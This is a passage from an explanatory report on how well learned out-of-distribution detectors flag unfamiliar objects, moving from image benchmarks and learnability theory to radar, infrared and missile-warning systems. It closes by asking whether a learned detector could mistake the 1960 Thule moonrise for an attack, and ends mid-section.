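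These results may make detectors look more reliable than they are. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each collection after seeing the results, which a designer could not do for an object that hasn't appeared yet. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, so it had probably seen many of the classes in ImageNet-OOD. But some older collections contain images that belong to ImageNet's classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

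Yang and colleagues compared their own method, CORE, with 16 existing scores in five combinations of network and training data. No score was reliably the best. The nearest-neighbour distance was among the better ones for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with an average AUROC of 0.815, but it did worse than guessing for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.448 and a miss rate of 97.7 per cent. CORE had the highest average AUROC, at 0.849, but the normalised Mahalanobis distance was close behind at 0.836.

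CORE provides some evidence against the claim that training discards whatever the classifier does not need. The feature remainder that it scores still helps to reveal unfamiliar inputs, and about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the remainder's usual direction. However, nothing ensures that the remainder will reveal a particular new object.

Another way to keep more information is to take features from an earlier layer of the network. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, did this with networks that draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Their method, PLUM, uses features from just before the layers that exist only to find and label the known classes. Past that point, feature distances quickly became less able to reveal unknown objects. This fits the argument that training for a fixed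 list of classes removes information, and it suggests that using earlier features can partly avoid the loss.

PLUM also compares each object only with familiar objects in boxes of similar size, separating boxes that touch the image border from those that do not. Small objects produce different scores from large ones, so a single threshold can flag too many of one and too few of the other. In one example, the network labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM ranked it within the most unfamiliar 1 per cent of comparable boxes. On standard tests with everyday photographs and driving scenes, its AUROC ranged from 0.915 to 0.975. But the familiar and unfamiliar images in those tests come from different datasets, so differences in photographic style may raise a detector's AUROC.

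### A harder benchmark

Rozumnyi and colleagues built their own collection to remove that advantage. Human annotators had originally assigned each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set to one of 1,000 classes. A later project rechecked the labels and could not assign 2,597 of the photographs to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these using image searches, a language model's descriptions and comparisons with similar classes. Two annotators judged every photograph, and a third helped settle disagreements.

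The 655 photographs that were kept clearly show something outside the list of classes, and they cover 522 kinds of object. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". Just over half show something closely related to the class they had been labelled as, such as a different breed of dog or a similar species.

EVA02-L with the normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 65.0 per cent of these photographs, compared with only 16.9 per cent of NINCO. Among eight classifiers, each paired with its best score, miss rates on the photographs ranged from 64.4 to 80.2 per cent. With 655 photographs, chance could shift each of these rates by up to about 4 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference from the NINCO result.

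AUROC was a much weaker warning. EVA02-L's lowest miss rate was 65.0 per cent on the new collection and 48.2 per cent on IN1k-OOD, but its best AUROCs were 0.842 and 0.833, so a designer who looked only at AUROC would have thought the new collection slightly easier.

Detectors' good results on earlier collections did not carry over to the new benchmark, whose unfamiliar objects closely resemble known classes. Its photographs are unusually difficult because they had already misled human annotators, so the 65 per cent miss rate does not establish how often detectors miss unfamiliar objects in general. A similar selection affects false alarms, because the unfamiliar objects that matter to a warning centre are mainly those its classifier labels as missiles, and these are likely to resemble missiles in at least some features.

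Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, offer another way to catch such objects. They can compare a picture with any list of names, so a designer can supply names for things outside the known classes. The detector then computes

familiar share = K ÷ (K + N),

where K is the picture's total similarity to the known names and N its total similarity to the extra names. It flags the picture if the share is low. Suppose the fish has a total similarity of 3 to ImageNet's class names and 1 to a list of unrelated extra names. Its familiar share is 0.75, and the detector may well accept it. If the list also includes "Denison barb", with a similarity of 20, the share falls to 3 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.13.

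Without extra names, the best vision-language model had a miss rate of 71.8 per cent. Adding names from a general dictionary reduced the lowest miss rate to 68.9 per cent. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which lowered it to about 51 per cent. When they supplied the correct names of all 522 kinds of object, it fell to 6.0 per cent.

The features of these models therefore contain nearly all the information needed, which makes them an exception to the argument against classifiers. But the detector can use that information only if a person or another program has supplied the right name. Broad pretraining turns much of the problem of detecting unfamiliar objects into the problem of listing them. A language model can make a longer list than designers can, but the gap between 51 and 6 per cent shows how much the lists still leave out.

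### Catching wrong labels is a different task

Researchers have reported impressive results with some recent methods on what sounds like the same problem. Shin and Kim tested their method CANARY, which combines softmax confidence with a nearest-neighbour distance, on 385 pairings of a network with changed conditions. By their main measure, it did at least as well as softmax confidence alone in 382, and in the other three it did worse by no more than the random variation between runs.

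In these tests, however, every image belonged to one of the network's known classes. The images were blurred, drawn in an unusual style, or photographed from odd angles, and the network sometimes mislabeled them. CANARY was meant to rank the correct predictions above the wrong ones. Shin and Kim state that catching such errors differs from flagging OOD inputs, and they report that scores designed for OOD detection are usually worse than plain softmax at catching misclassifications.

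For a missile detector, CANARY's task would include cases where a faulty receiver makes a known type of missile look like a satellite. The tests did not include new types of object for which no label exists. CANARY might still flag one, but its 382 successes are not evidence that it would. The gains are also small when softmax already works well. For two versions of the same transformer, they were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC.

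A working system would need to catch both unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels, and Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) evaluated the two together in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They gave a classifier a separate score and threshold for each, and accepted a prediction only if it passed both thresholds. Adding an OOD score to softmax confidence helped considerably with far OOD inputs but very little with near OOD inputs.

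### Noticing what is missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that output scores work as well as they do on far OOD inputs because they mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on dogs and bicycles learns to respond to features like fur and wheels. A picture of a bottle contains few of these, so the class scores are low and the detector flags it, even if the network did not respond to anything distinctive about bottles.

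Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and counted how many of its features each image activated above a chosen threshold. Images from the six known classes activated about ten features, while images from the other four classes activated about six.

They then checked whether the missing responses came from the objects or from the backgrounds. They trained a network on eight classes of photographs with outlined objects and kept seven other classes as unfamiliar. They blurred the object in each familiar photograph, left the background sharp, and noted which features changed. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the class score accounted for nearly all the variation in how unfamiliar the 857 new images seemed. For the image with the lowest score, weaker responses from these features lowered the score by 6.2, while the three other kinds of feature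 together lowered it by about 1.3.

The hypothesis also led to predictions that they could test:

- Hiding a familiar object should make it seem unfamiliar. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling known from new fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Learning more classes should give the network more specific features. Training on 80 extra classes alongside the original ten raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.
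- The largest class score should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.

The last result, the Mahalanobis distance's weak performance in 2022, now looks less convincing as support for the hypothesis. Unfamiliar images tend to produce short feature vectors, and the distance often accepted these images as familiar until Müller and Hein corrected it. The corrected distance beats the largest class score on average in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and versions of it were the best of 21 scores for six of the eight classifiers in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests. The weak performance may have come from a fixable fault in the distance. The experiments on blurring and extra classes do not depend on the 2022 comparison.

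If the hypothesis is right, a network's outputs will give little warning about an object that has all the familiar features plus something new. Track D in the earlier radar example was such an object, with the speed and climb angle of a missile but an unusually long echo. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a familiar object to keep an unfamiliar one in the same image from being detected, because the familiar object supplies all the familiar features. They suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately.

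Dietterich and Guyer suspect that networks may detect only the kinds of variation present in their training data. They compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats later behaved as if they were almost blind to lines in the other direction.

### What familiar examples alone can teach

All these results concern particular networks and scores, and another method could in principle do better. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what any method could achieve if it learned only from familiar examples. They considered families of situations, each with a familiar source, an unfamiliar source, and a proportion in which the two are mixed. They call OOD detection learnable for a family if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error possible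 with the available decision rules. The same rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the family.

No method can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in every possible situation. This holds whenever the available rules offer more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. The main obstacle is overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input.

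Suppose 10 per cent of familiar tracks and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones have a certain speed. If 1 per cent of all tracks are unfamiliar, then out of 10,000 tracks, 990 familiar and 50 unfamiliar ones will have that speed, and accepting them all as familiar causes fewer errors than flagging them. If half of all tracks are unfamiliar, 500 familiar and 2,500 unfamiliar ones will have that speed, and flagging them causes fewer errors. The training data contain only familiar tracks, so adding more of them would not help to estimate what proportion of tracks are unfamiliar or how often unfamiliar tracks have that speed.

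Even without overlap, the task can be unlearnable. For the standard type of ReLU network, Fang and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large network can learn to detect every non-overlapping source only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but this gives little practical assurance. An image of only ten by ten pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions, and the theorem does not show that any practical amount of data would be enough.

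Detection is more promising for far OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error as the training data grow, provided that every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones, inputs stay within a bounded range, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. This matches the experiments, in which far OOD inputs are much easier to detect. But designers cannot check the distance condition for an object that nobody has recorded. Near OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible.

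They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), extends the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors and again includes several impossibility theorems.

These theorems require one rate of improvement to hold for every situation in a family. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax this requirement by letting the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results then become positive, and they provide algorithms for the cases that can be learned. However, if the amount of data needed depends on facts about the unfamiliar source, someone building a detector can't tell beforehand whether the recordings are sufficient.

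## Radar and infrared detectors, and what is public about missile warning

On radar data, as on photographs, out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors often miss new objects that resemble known ones, and some standard scores do worse than guessing. These results come from small radar datasets of vehicles, ships and human faces, not missiles in flight. No OOD test of a missile-warning detector appears to be public, and there is little public evidence about where, if anywhere, warning systems use learned detectors.

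Only a small share of the research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has dealt with radar. A review of 3D applications by Li and colleagues lists 12 earlier surveys of OOD detection and related problems, eight of which cover only ordinary colour images. Of the 21 test datasets in the review, one consists of radar data and another includes infrared images for industrial inspection.

### Vehicles in radar images

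Much of the radar work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which a moving antenna collects echoes from many positions and a computer combines them into a picture of the ground. Researchers often test on MSTAR, a set of real SAR images of ten vehicle types, most of them military.

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested a classifier trained to recognise only seven of the ten types. A network first learned general features from unlabelled radar images, mostly of ships. A small classifier then learned the seven types from at most 25 labelled images of each, and the other three types served as unfamiliar objects. The OOD score was the softmax confidence. Inkawhich trained one version of the classifier normally and the other with outlier exposure, using the unlabelled images as sample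 outliers. The table gives the average AUROC over 250 runs with 25 labelled images per type.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out vehicle types | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated radar images, three backgrounds | 0.525 to 0.683 | 0.872 to 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

With ordinary training, the classifier was more confident about random noise than about a real vehicle in almost four out of five comparisons. Outlier exposure fixed this problem almost completely, but it barely helped with the held-out vehicles, which are the closest match to a new type of missile. More labelled examples helped with those vehicles, but with one image per type, even the better classifier had an AUROC of only 0.56 on them.

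Inkawhich also tested known vehicles from a new angle, using images taken from 30 degrees above the horizontal instead of the 17 degrees used in training. In a version with four vehicle types, the classifier still identified about 81 per cent of these correctly, but its confidence in them was about as low as in vehicles it had never been trained on. A threshold strict enough to flag most new vehicles would therefore also flag most known ones seen from 30 degrees. Inkawhich concluded that this design could not accept known vehicles at the new angle and still flag new ones. A missile detector could have the same trade-off between recognising a known missile on an unusual path and flagging a new one.

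A flag may also be a weak indicator of whether the label is wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained 50 copies of a network on simulated SAR images of ten vehicle types, with heavy random noise added. They flagged test images by nearest-neighbour distance, using a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of familiar images. The table gives the range across the four copies they examined most closely.

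| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise (familiar) | 1.3 to 1.6% | 94 to 96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48 to 92% | 91 to 99% |
| Real, similar angle | 16 to 32% | 69 to 87% |
| Real, about 30 degrees | 82 to 96% | 26 to 81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no correct label |
| Random noise | 100% | no correct label |

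Every copy classified the clean simulated images more accurately than the real ones, but also flagged far more of the simulated images. On the 30-degree images, the copy that flagged the most was also the most accurate. Discarding the images it flagged would have removed 87 of its 92 correct classifications.

The flag was still somewhat informative. On real images from a similar angle, all four copies were more accurate on the images they accepted (76 to 92 per cent) than on those they flagged (52 to 78 per cent). The study is good evidence that flags can fail to match errors when a known object's appearance changes, though its 30-degree set held only 114 images of two vehicle types. It included no new types of vehicle, so it provides no evidence about new objects that resemble known ones.

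### Ships seen by two satellites

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two collections of satellite radar images, with resolutions of about 1.5 metres and about 20 metres, and kept three classes: cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They trained classifiers on two classes at a time and measured how well different scores picked out the held-out third class. Each AUROC in the table is the best among six pretrained networks.

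| Resolution | Held-out class | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Cargo | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 m | Fishing | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 m | Tanker | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 20 m | Cargo | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 20 m | Fishing | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 20 m | Tanker | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Distance to the nearest class mean was the best score for tankers in one collection and worse than guessing in the other. These figures also overstate real performance, because they come from the best of six networks, and a designer could not make that choice for a class that nobody had recorded.

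A third score, based on disagreement, stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 throughout. To compute it, Awais and colleagues ran each image through the classifier ten times, switching off some units at random, and measured how much the answers varied. They expected this weak result because they switched off units only in the small final classifier, so all ten runs relied on the same features. If those features made a tanker look like a cargo ship, switching off units in the final layers could not reveal the error.

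Changing the radar caused errors even without a new class. One network, trained on the coarse images and tested on the sharp ones, recognised 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships but no tankers or fishing boats. Its overall accuracy was still 64 per cent, because most of the ships were cargo ships. An engineer who checked only that figure after moving a detector to a new sensor might not notice that it had stopped recognising two of its three classes. The distance scores were often close to chance at identifying wrong labels, both within one collection and across the two.

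### Radar data without pictures

A missile-warning radar may produce a range profile, which records the strength of the echo at successive distances along the beam, but it does not usually produce a picture of its target. A long object tends to give a longer profile than a short one. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that identifies targets from such profiles while several kinds of jamming interfere with the radar. With an added method for rejecting unknown targets, the network accepted 99.75 per cent of known targets, and its AUROC for separating unknown from known was 0.905. That is a strong result under jamming, but the AUROC doesn't give the share of unknown targets that the network would also accept at such a lenient threshold.

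Scores developed on photographs can fail badly on radar data. For *FARE* (2025), Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues recorded 16 people's faces from 25 centimetres away with a small 60-gigahertz radar. They trained a standard network to recognise five of them, which it did with 99.15 per cent accuracy, and used the other eleven as strangers. The AUROC of softmax confidence was between 0.26 and 0.45, depending on which of the five they compared with the strangers. The AUROC of energy ranged from 0.29 to 0.67, and that of Mahalanobis distance from 0.43 to 0.64.

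GradNorm, a score based on how much the network's weights would change in response to an input, gave the oddest result. Its AUROC was between 0 and 0.16, so it usually ranked strangers as more familiar than the known people. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to between 0.84 and 1, but only someone with recordings of strangers could discover that.

Kahya and colleagues' method places a small autoencoder after each layer of the classifier and adds up the reconstruction errors. It reached an average AUROC of 0.969. With an autoencoder on the first layer alone, the AUROC was 0.898, and each further layer raised it. This fits the evidence from photographs that earlier layers keep information that the final features lose. The miss rate at 95 percent acceptance still ranged from 0 to 30 percent across the five people. The dataset has more than 100,000 frames, but they come from two-minute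 recordings of only 16 people, so they are much less varied than that many independent frames would be.

### Infrared detectors

Infrared sensors on warning satellites may supply even less detail. *Point Source Target Detection and Localization in Single Frame Infrared Imagery* (2023) explains that missile threats often appear to them as dim points. A point has no outline, so a detector has to rely on the point's brightness and, over several frames, on how it moves and changes. Because there are so few features, a new object may be more likely to match a familiar one in all of them.

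Most work on infrared missile data has concerned known classes. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, Resch trained a network to distinguish a missile's reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, from spent missile parts and debris, using the change in each object's infrared signal over several seconds. The network identified the reentry vehicle in 97 per cent of cases. The training and test signals were both simulated and came from the same source, so this result does not measure how the network would handle an object that the simulation left out.

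*Neural network approaches for multi-spectral missile discrimination* (Altinigneli and Gadaleta, 2008) describes a related difficulty in systems that trigger countermeasures against incoming missiles. Anything the sensor can detect reaches the classifier and can potentially trigger an alarm. Designers can tune the alarm threshold for objects whose scores they can measure in advance, but this does not establish how the classifier will score an object they have never recorded.

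### Training on simulations

Real recordings of missiles are scarce, so simulation is an obvious substitute. In a 2019 thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks*, Sinn trained networks on simulated satellite imagery to detect moving objects too small to show any shape. Such training may not carry over fully to real sensors.

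In the Navy and Air Force experiment on vehicles, networks trained on simulated images classified only 11 to 26 per cent of real images correctly, averaged over the ten classes, before the researchers added noise to the training images. Guessing would have given 10 per cent. With the best noise level, the networks classified 73 to 92 per cent correctly, but the researchers found that level by trying different values on real images. Engineers who train a detector on simulated mass attacks cannot make the same adjustment, because they have no real attack to test it on.

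Simulation can also leave traces that a detector learns by mistake. If engineers paste simulated vehicles into real radar backgrounds, the detector may learn to recognise the pasting. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) proposes testing for this by pasting in a simulated tree and a simulated country house and checking whether the detector ignores them. The paper treats success as evidence of robustness to OOD data in general, which goes too far. The test uses 21 images of each object, and a detector could pass it and still mistake a bulldozer for a tank.

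### Detectors that count the unfamiliar as a target

Several recent radar studies use OOD detection to find targets rather than to flag inputs the system cannot identify. They train models only on clutter and noise, and count any echo with a high OOD score as a target.

Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders*, provide a simple example. They begin with the usual statement of the detection problem:

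- no target: z = c + n
- target present: z = αp + c + n

Here z is the received signal, c is clutter and n is noise from the receiver. The pattern p is what a target moving at a given speed should produce, and α is the unknown strength of its echo. The signal is converted into a profile of 16 values, one for each band of speeds towards or away from the radar. The method then has four steps:

1. Simulate 15,000 profiles that contain no target. Use two-thirds for training and the rest to check progress.
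2. Train an autoencoder to compress each profile into 12 numbers and rebuild it. The "variational" kind adds a penalty that keeps the compressed values close to a standard bell curve.
3. Simulate another 5,000 profiles without targets, and choose the threshold λ that 1 per cent of them, or 50, exceed.
4. Declare a target whenever the reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖² is at least λ.

None of these steps uses the target pattern p, because the detector relies only on reconstructing target echoes poorly. In simulations with the simplest kind of clutter, it matched a classical detector that had been given the exact noise statistics. In simulations with irregular clutter and receiver noise, it beat classical detectors that had to estimate those statistics.

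As an example with invented numbers, suppose a sea radar produces profiles of only four values and the threshold is 0.5. The training recordings contain waves but no birds.

| Source of echo | Profile | Rebuilt profile | Error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary waves | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.02 | no target |
| Small boat | 1.0, 0.8, 2.0, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 1.69 | target |
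| Flock of birds | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 1.6 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.44 | target |

The autoencoder rebuilds both the flock and the boat badly because neither was in the training data, so the detector reports a target in both cases. The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent does not limit this error, because it applies only to the kinds of clutter used to set the threshold. The detector would report every flock that looked like this one.

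This differs from a classifier with an unknown flag. Even if both designs worked perfectly, they would give different outputs for the same objects:

| Object | Classifier with an unknown flag | Detector trained on clutter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar clutter | clutter | no target |
| Known missile | missile | target |
| New natural echo | unknown | target |
| New type of missile | unknown | target |

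The last row shows a real advantage of the clutter-trained design. It can detect a weapon without having seen examples of one, so an enemy could not evade it merely by building something new. Classical radar detectors also report many natural echoes, because the pattern p describes little more than a speed, and a flock of birds at that speed would match it. Radar engineers accept this because detection is only the first stage, and later stages work out what the object is. These reports become dangerous when a later stage, or a person, takes "target" to mean "missile".

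A follow-up study partly brings the target pattern back. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, combine an improved autoencoder with a classical detector that does look for the pattern p. Each detector gives a p-value, the share of clutter that would score at least as high, and the combined score is

S = −[w · ln p_classical + (1 − w) · ln p_autoencoder],

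where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5 and a new natural echo gets a classical p-value of 0.5, which means that it looks no more like a target than average clutter does. Suppose its autoencoder p-value is 0.001, because it is very unfamiliar. Then

S = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 6.91 ≈ 3.8.

If the two p-values were independent for ordinary clutter, the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be about 3.3. The combined detector would still declare a target, even though one of its two parts had detected nothing. A larger w would reduce this effect but lose some of the autoencoder's sensitivity.

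The researchers also tested this version on two recordings of real sea clutter from the South African coast. On the raw data, the autoencoder alone did worse than the best classical detector at finding echoes in the speed band where clutter is strongest. After the researchers adjusted each signal using the clutter at neighbouring distances, the combined detector could pick up echoes roughly 10 to 35 per cent weaker than the best classical detector could. The gain is useful, but the false-alarm rate was again 1 per cent. Each recording covers 96 distances, so the detector would raise about one false alarm each time it checked them all. A warning system would need a far lower rate, and far more clutter recordings to set the threshold.

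The same reversal appears with radar images. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) treats patches of open sea as familiar and patches with a ship or a wake as OOD. It uses an image generator trained on photographs, with no further training on radar, and measures how consistently the generator responds when a patch is flipped, rotated or slightly shifted. The inconsistency is low over open water and concentrated on ships and their wakes, even though a wake is only disturbed water. This helps with finding ships, but an iceberg or an unusual wave pattern might well produce a similar response.

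### What is public about missile warning

The clearest public case of machine learning on American space-based infrared data is in intelligence analysis. According to *Using AI to Aid GEOINT Analysis* in Trajectory Magazine, a squadron at the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center has added machine-learning algorithms to its tools for analyzing this data. The article reports that the algorithms detect and track more accurately and automate some steps. The squadron's products go to the intelligence agencies, so this doesn't establish that the same algorithms help decide whether to raise an alarm.

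The case closest to missile warning is a contractor's announcement. Northrop Grumman developed a program for the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites the United States uses to detect missile launches by their heat. C4ISRNET calls the program False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning and reports that Space Force staff track thousands of potential missile incidents each month. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. If the program removed 80 per cent of those, 240 would remain for each launch. Most of these are presumably tracks that analysts routinely dismiss, not warnings of the kind that reached NORAD in 1960.

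The 80 per cent is the vendor's figure, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many real launches the program also discards, including launches of missiles unlike those in its training data. A program that discarded 80 per cent of all tracks at random would remove about 80 per cent of the false ones, along with about 80 per cent of the real launches. If the program is a closed-set classifier with the labels "launch" and "false track", it could label the launch of a new type of missile as a false track. Both reports describe plans for delivery or operational use in 2025, so they do not confirm that the program entered service.

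Official policy deals more with human control than with software. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise seems to cover attack warning, which informs such a decision, but it would allow a learned program to filter the data before any person looked at them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment that leaves out warning. There is little reliable public information on whether Russian or Chinese warning systems contain learned detectors.

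There seem to be no public OOD results for any of these systems that state which objects the testers held out and how many of them the system accepted as familiar. Militaries have good reasons to keep such figures secret, since a list of the objects that a detector misses would help an attacker. Classified tests may therefore exist, but outsiders can judge the systems only by analogy with published work on vehicles, ships and simulated clutter.

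## Would a learned detector call a moonrise an attack?

Without public tests of missile detectors, any answer has to come from reasoning. The case for "yes, and silently" has four premises:

1. The new object is absent from the training data.
2. The detector must choose a label from a fixed list.
3. The object resembles an attack in the features that separate attacks from clutter.
4. No OOD score crosses its threshold.

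If all four premises are true, the detector labels the object an attack and does not flag it as unknown. The moon fits some premises better than others.

### Is the object absent from the training data?

Borning argued that the hardest part of building a complex military system is specifying what it should do. Contracts typically required a test for every item in the specification, so an event that nobody had specified had no test. A mathematical proof of the program would not have helped at Thule, because such a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. Simulations have a similar weakness, since designers test for the circumstances they expect.

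A learned detector avoids part of this problem if its examples come from recordings, since a year of recordings would include many moonrises. Borning conceded that routine operation quickly uncovers problems like the rising moon, and at Thule it took less than a week.

But recordings have gaps too. Electronics World reported in August 1960 that the Thule radars were already transmitting in an "exhaustive test program". The moon must have risen over Greenland many times between then and 5 October, yet the computer's rules did not allow for it. The radars may have run at low power, or without the computers connected. Engineers collecting training data in those weeks could have missed the moon for the same reasons. They could also have recorded it and deleted it, because people who prepare training data often discard readings they cannot label or that look like equipment faults.

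A simulation could include something like the moon by accident. If engineers generated echoes from objects at random distances up to a million miles, some would resemble the moon's. But engineers who know their radar has a range of 2,900 miles have little reason to simulate anything farther away.

The moon is also easier to record than most novel inputs. If an event happens at random, r times a year on average, the chance that T years of recordings contain no example of it is e^(−rT). Suppose 50 other kinds of natural event can fool the radar, each about once in ten years. One year of recordings would then contain no example of about 45 of them. About five kinds would occur in the following year, and about four of those would be new to the detector.

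Borning gives the example of the ARPANET, an early American computer network that ran for several years before an unusual hardware failure brought it all down in 1980. He worried most about periods of high international tension, when warning systems matter most and nobody can safely arrange a test. So the premise is doubtful for the moon, at least after a year of careful recording, but much more likely to hold for rare events and for anything that happens only in a crisis.

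### Must the detector choose a label?

Designers can give a classifier a reject option, which lets it decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs c. If the classifier's confidence is p, and p is accurate, then giving a label costs 1 − p on average. Declining is cheaper whenever

p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the detector declines to label an input whenever its confidence is below 0.9. The premise is therefore false as a claim about what designers have to build, but declining helps only when the classifier is undecided. If the classifier gives an unfamiliar object a confidence of 0.99, the detector still labels it, because the rule relies on the confidence being accurate.

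Even a detector that must choose a label may choose "clutter" and silently dismiss a real threat. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of self-driving cars, describes a similar failure, in which a Tesla did not detect a truck crossing its path and crashed without braking or warning the driver. Tesla said that the camera had missed the white truck against a bright sky, and that the radar, which ignores overhead road signs to prevent false braking, had filtered the truck out as one. That filter may have been hand-written, but a learned detector with a "clutter" label can make the same mistake.

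With a low enough alarm threshold, though, an unfamiliar object can set off the alarm even if "clutter" is the winning label.

### Does the object resemble an attack?

Harmless things sometimes resemble military ones. Borning recounts that in November 1956 an American headquarters in Europe received a report of unidentified jets over Turkey. The "jets" turned out to be a flock of swans. That report did not come from a learned detector, but a learned detector more recently made a mistake involving the moon.

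In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car's driver-assistance system repeatedly mistaking a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light while he drove on a highway. Levin reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that a second owner posted a similar video. Other owners had reported that their cars mistook the sun for a red light and a stop sign pictured on a billboard for a real one. The traffic-light feature was still in beta, and drivers had to turn it on themselves.

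The effect on the car's speed is less certain than the wrong label. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 145* lists the slowing as alleged. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, someone pointed out that the speed on the screen did not appear to change, and the driver replied that the slowing was noticeable but not firm.

None of these reports gives the system's confidence or establishes whether its training images included the moon. The images probably did, since a large enough collection of night driving footage will include it. The incident is therefore good evidence that a learned system can confuse the moon with something it resembles, but weak evidence that a gap in the training data caused the confusion.

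In a single image, the moon is easy to confuse with a traffic light because the two can appear the same size. The moon is about half a degree wide, as is a 30-centimetre traffic light seen from 33 metres away. At a highway speed of about 30 metres per second, a car would pass that light in just over a second, while the moon would stay ahead and not grow. A system could use this difference if it compared images over several seconds, but not if it classified each image separately.

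People who test traffic-light detectors now know that the moon can cause errors. *TigAug* (2025), a paper on testing such detectors with altered images, cites the incident. But they learned of the problem only after it happened on the road, much as the engineers at Thule had learned about moonrise.

The main objection to this premise is that an object may resemble an attack in some measurements and not in others. McManus, the former Thule technician, writes in *BMEWS* that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the moon's echoes did not fit the computer's model of a real threat. He attributes the alarm to the number of echoes, which overwhelmed the system. If he is right, those measurements could have distinguished the moon from an attack, and a learned detector's classification would depend on whether it used them.

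### Would an OOD score miss it?

An OOD score is more likely to fail on an object that resembles an attack, because many scores use the same features as the labels, as Li and colleagues pointed out. On the harder image benchmark described earlier, miss rates were much higher for objects that had also misled human annotators. Multiplying separate estimates of the chance of a resemblance and the chance of a missed flag would therefore be wrong.

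Warning centres may also need higher thresholds than researchers use. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and the scores of unfamiliar inputs follow one with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs is then 1.64, and it misses 9 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A busy radar might have to accept 99.99 per cent of familiar inputs to keep the number of false flags manageable. That raises the threshold to 3.72, which misses 76 per cent of unfamiliar inputs.

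However, designers can choose which measurements a score uses, including some that the classifier ignores. A single extreme value, such as the moon's 20-minute passage between the fans, may be enough to flag an input.

### The 1960 echo in four designs

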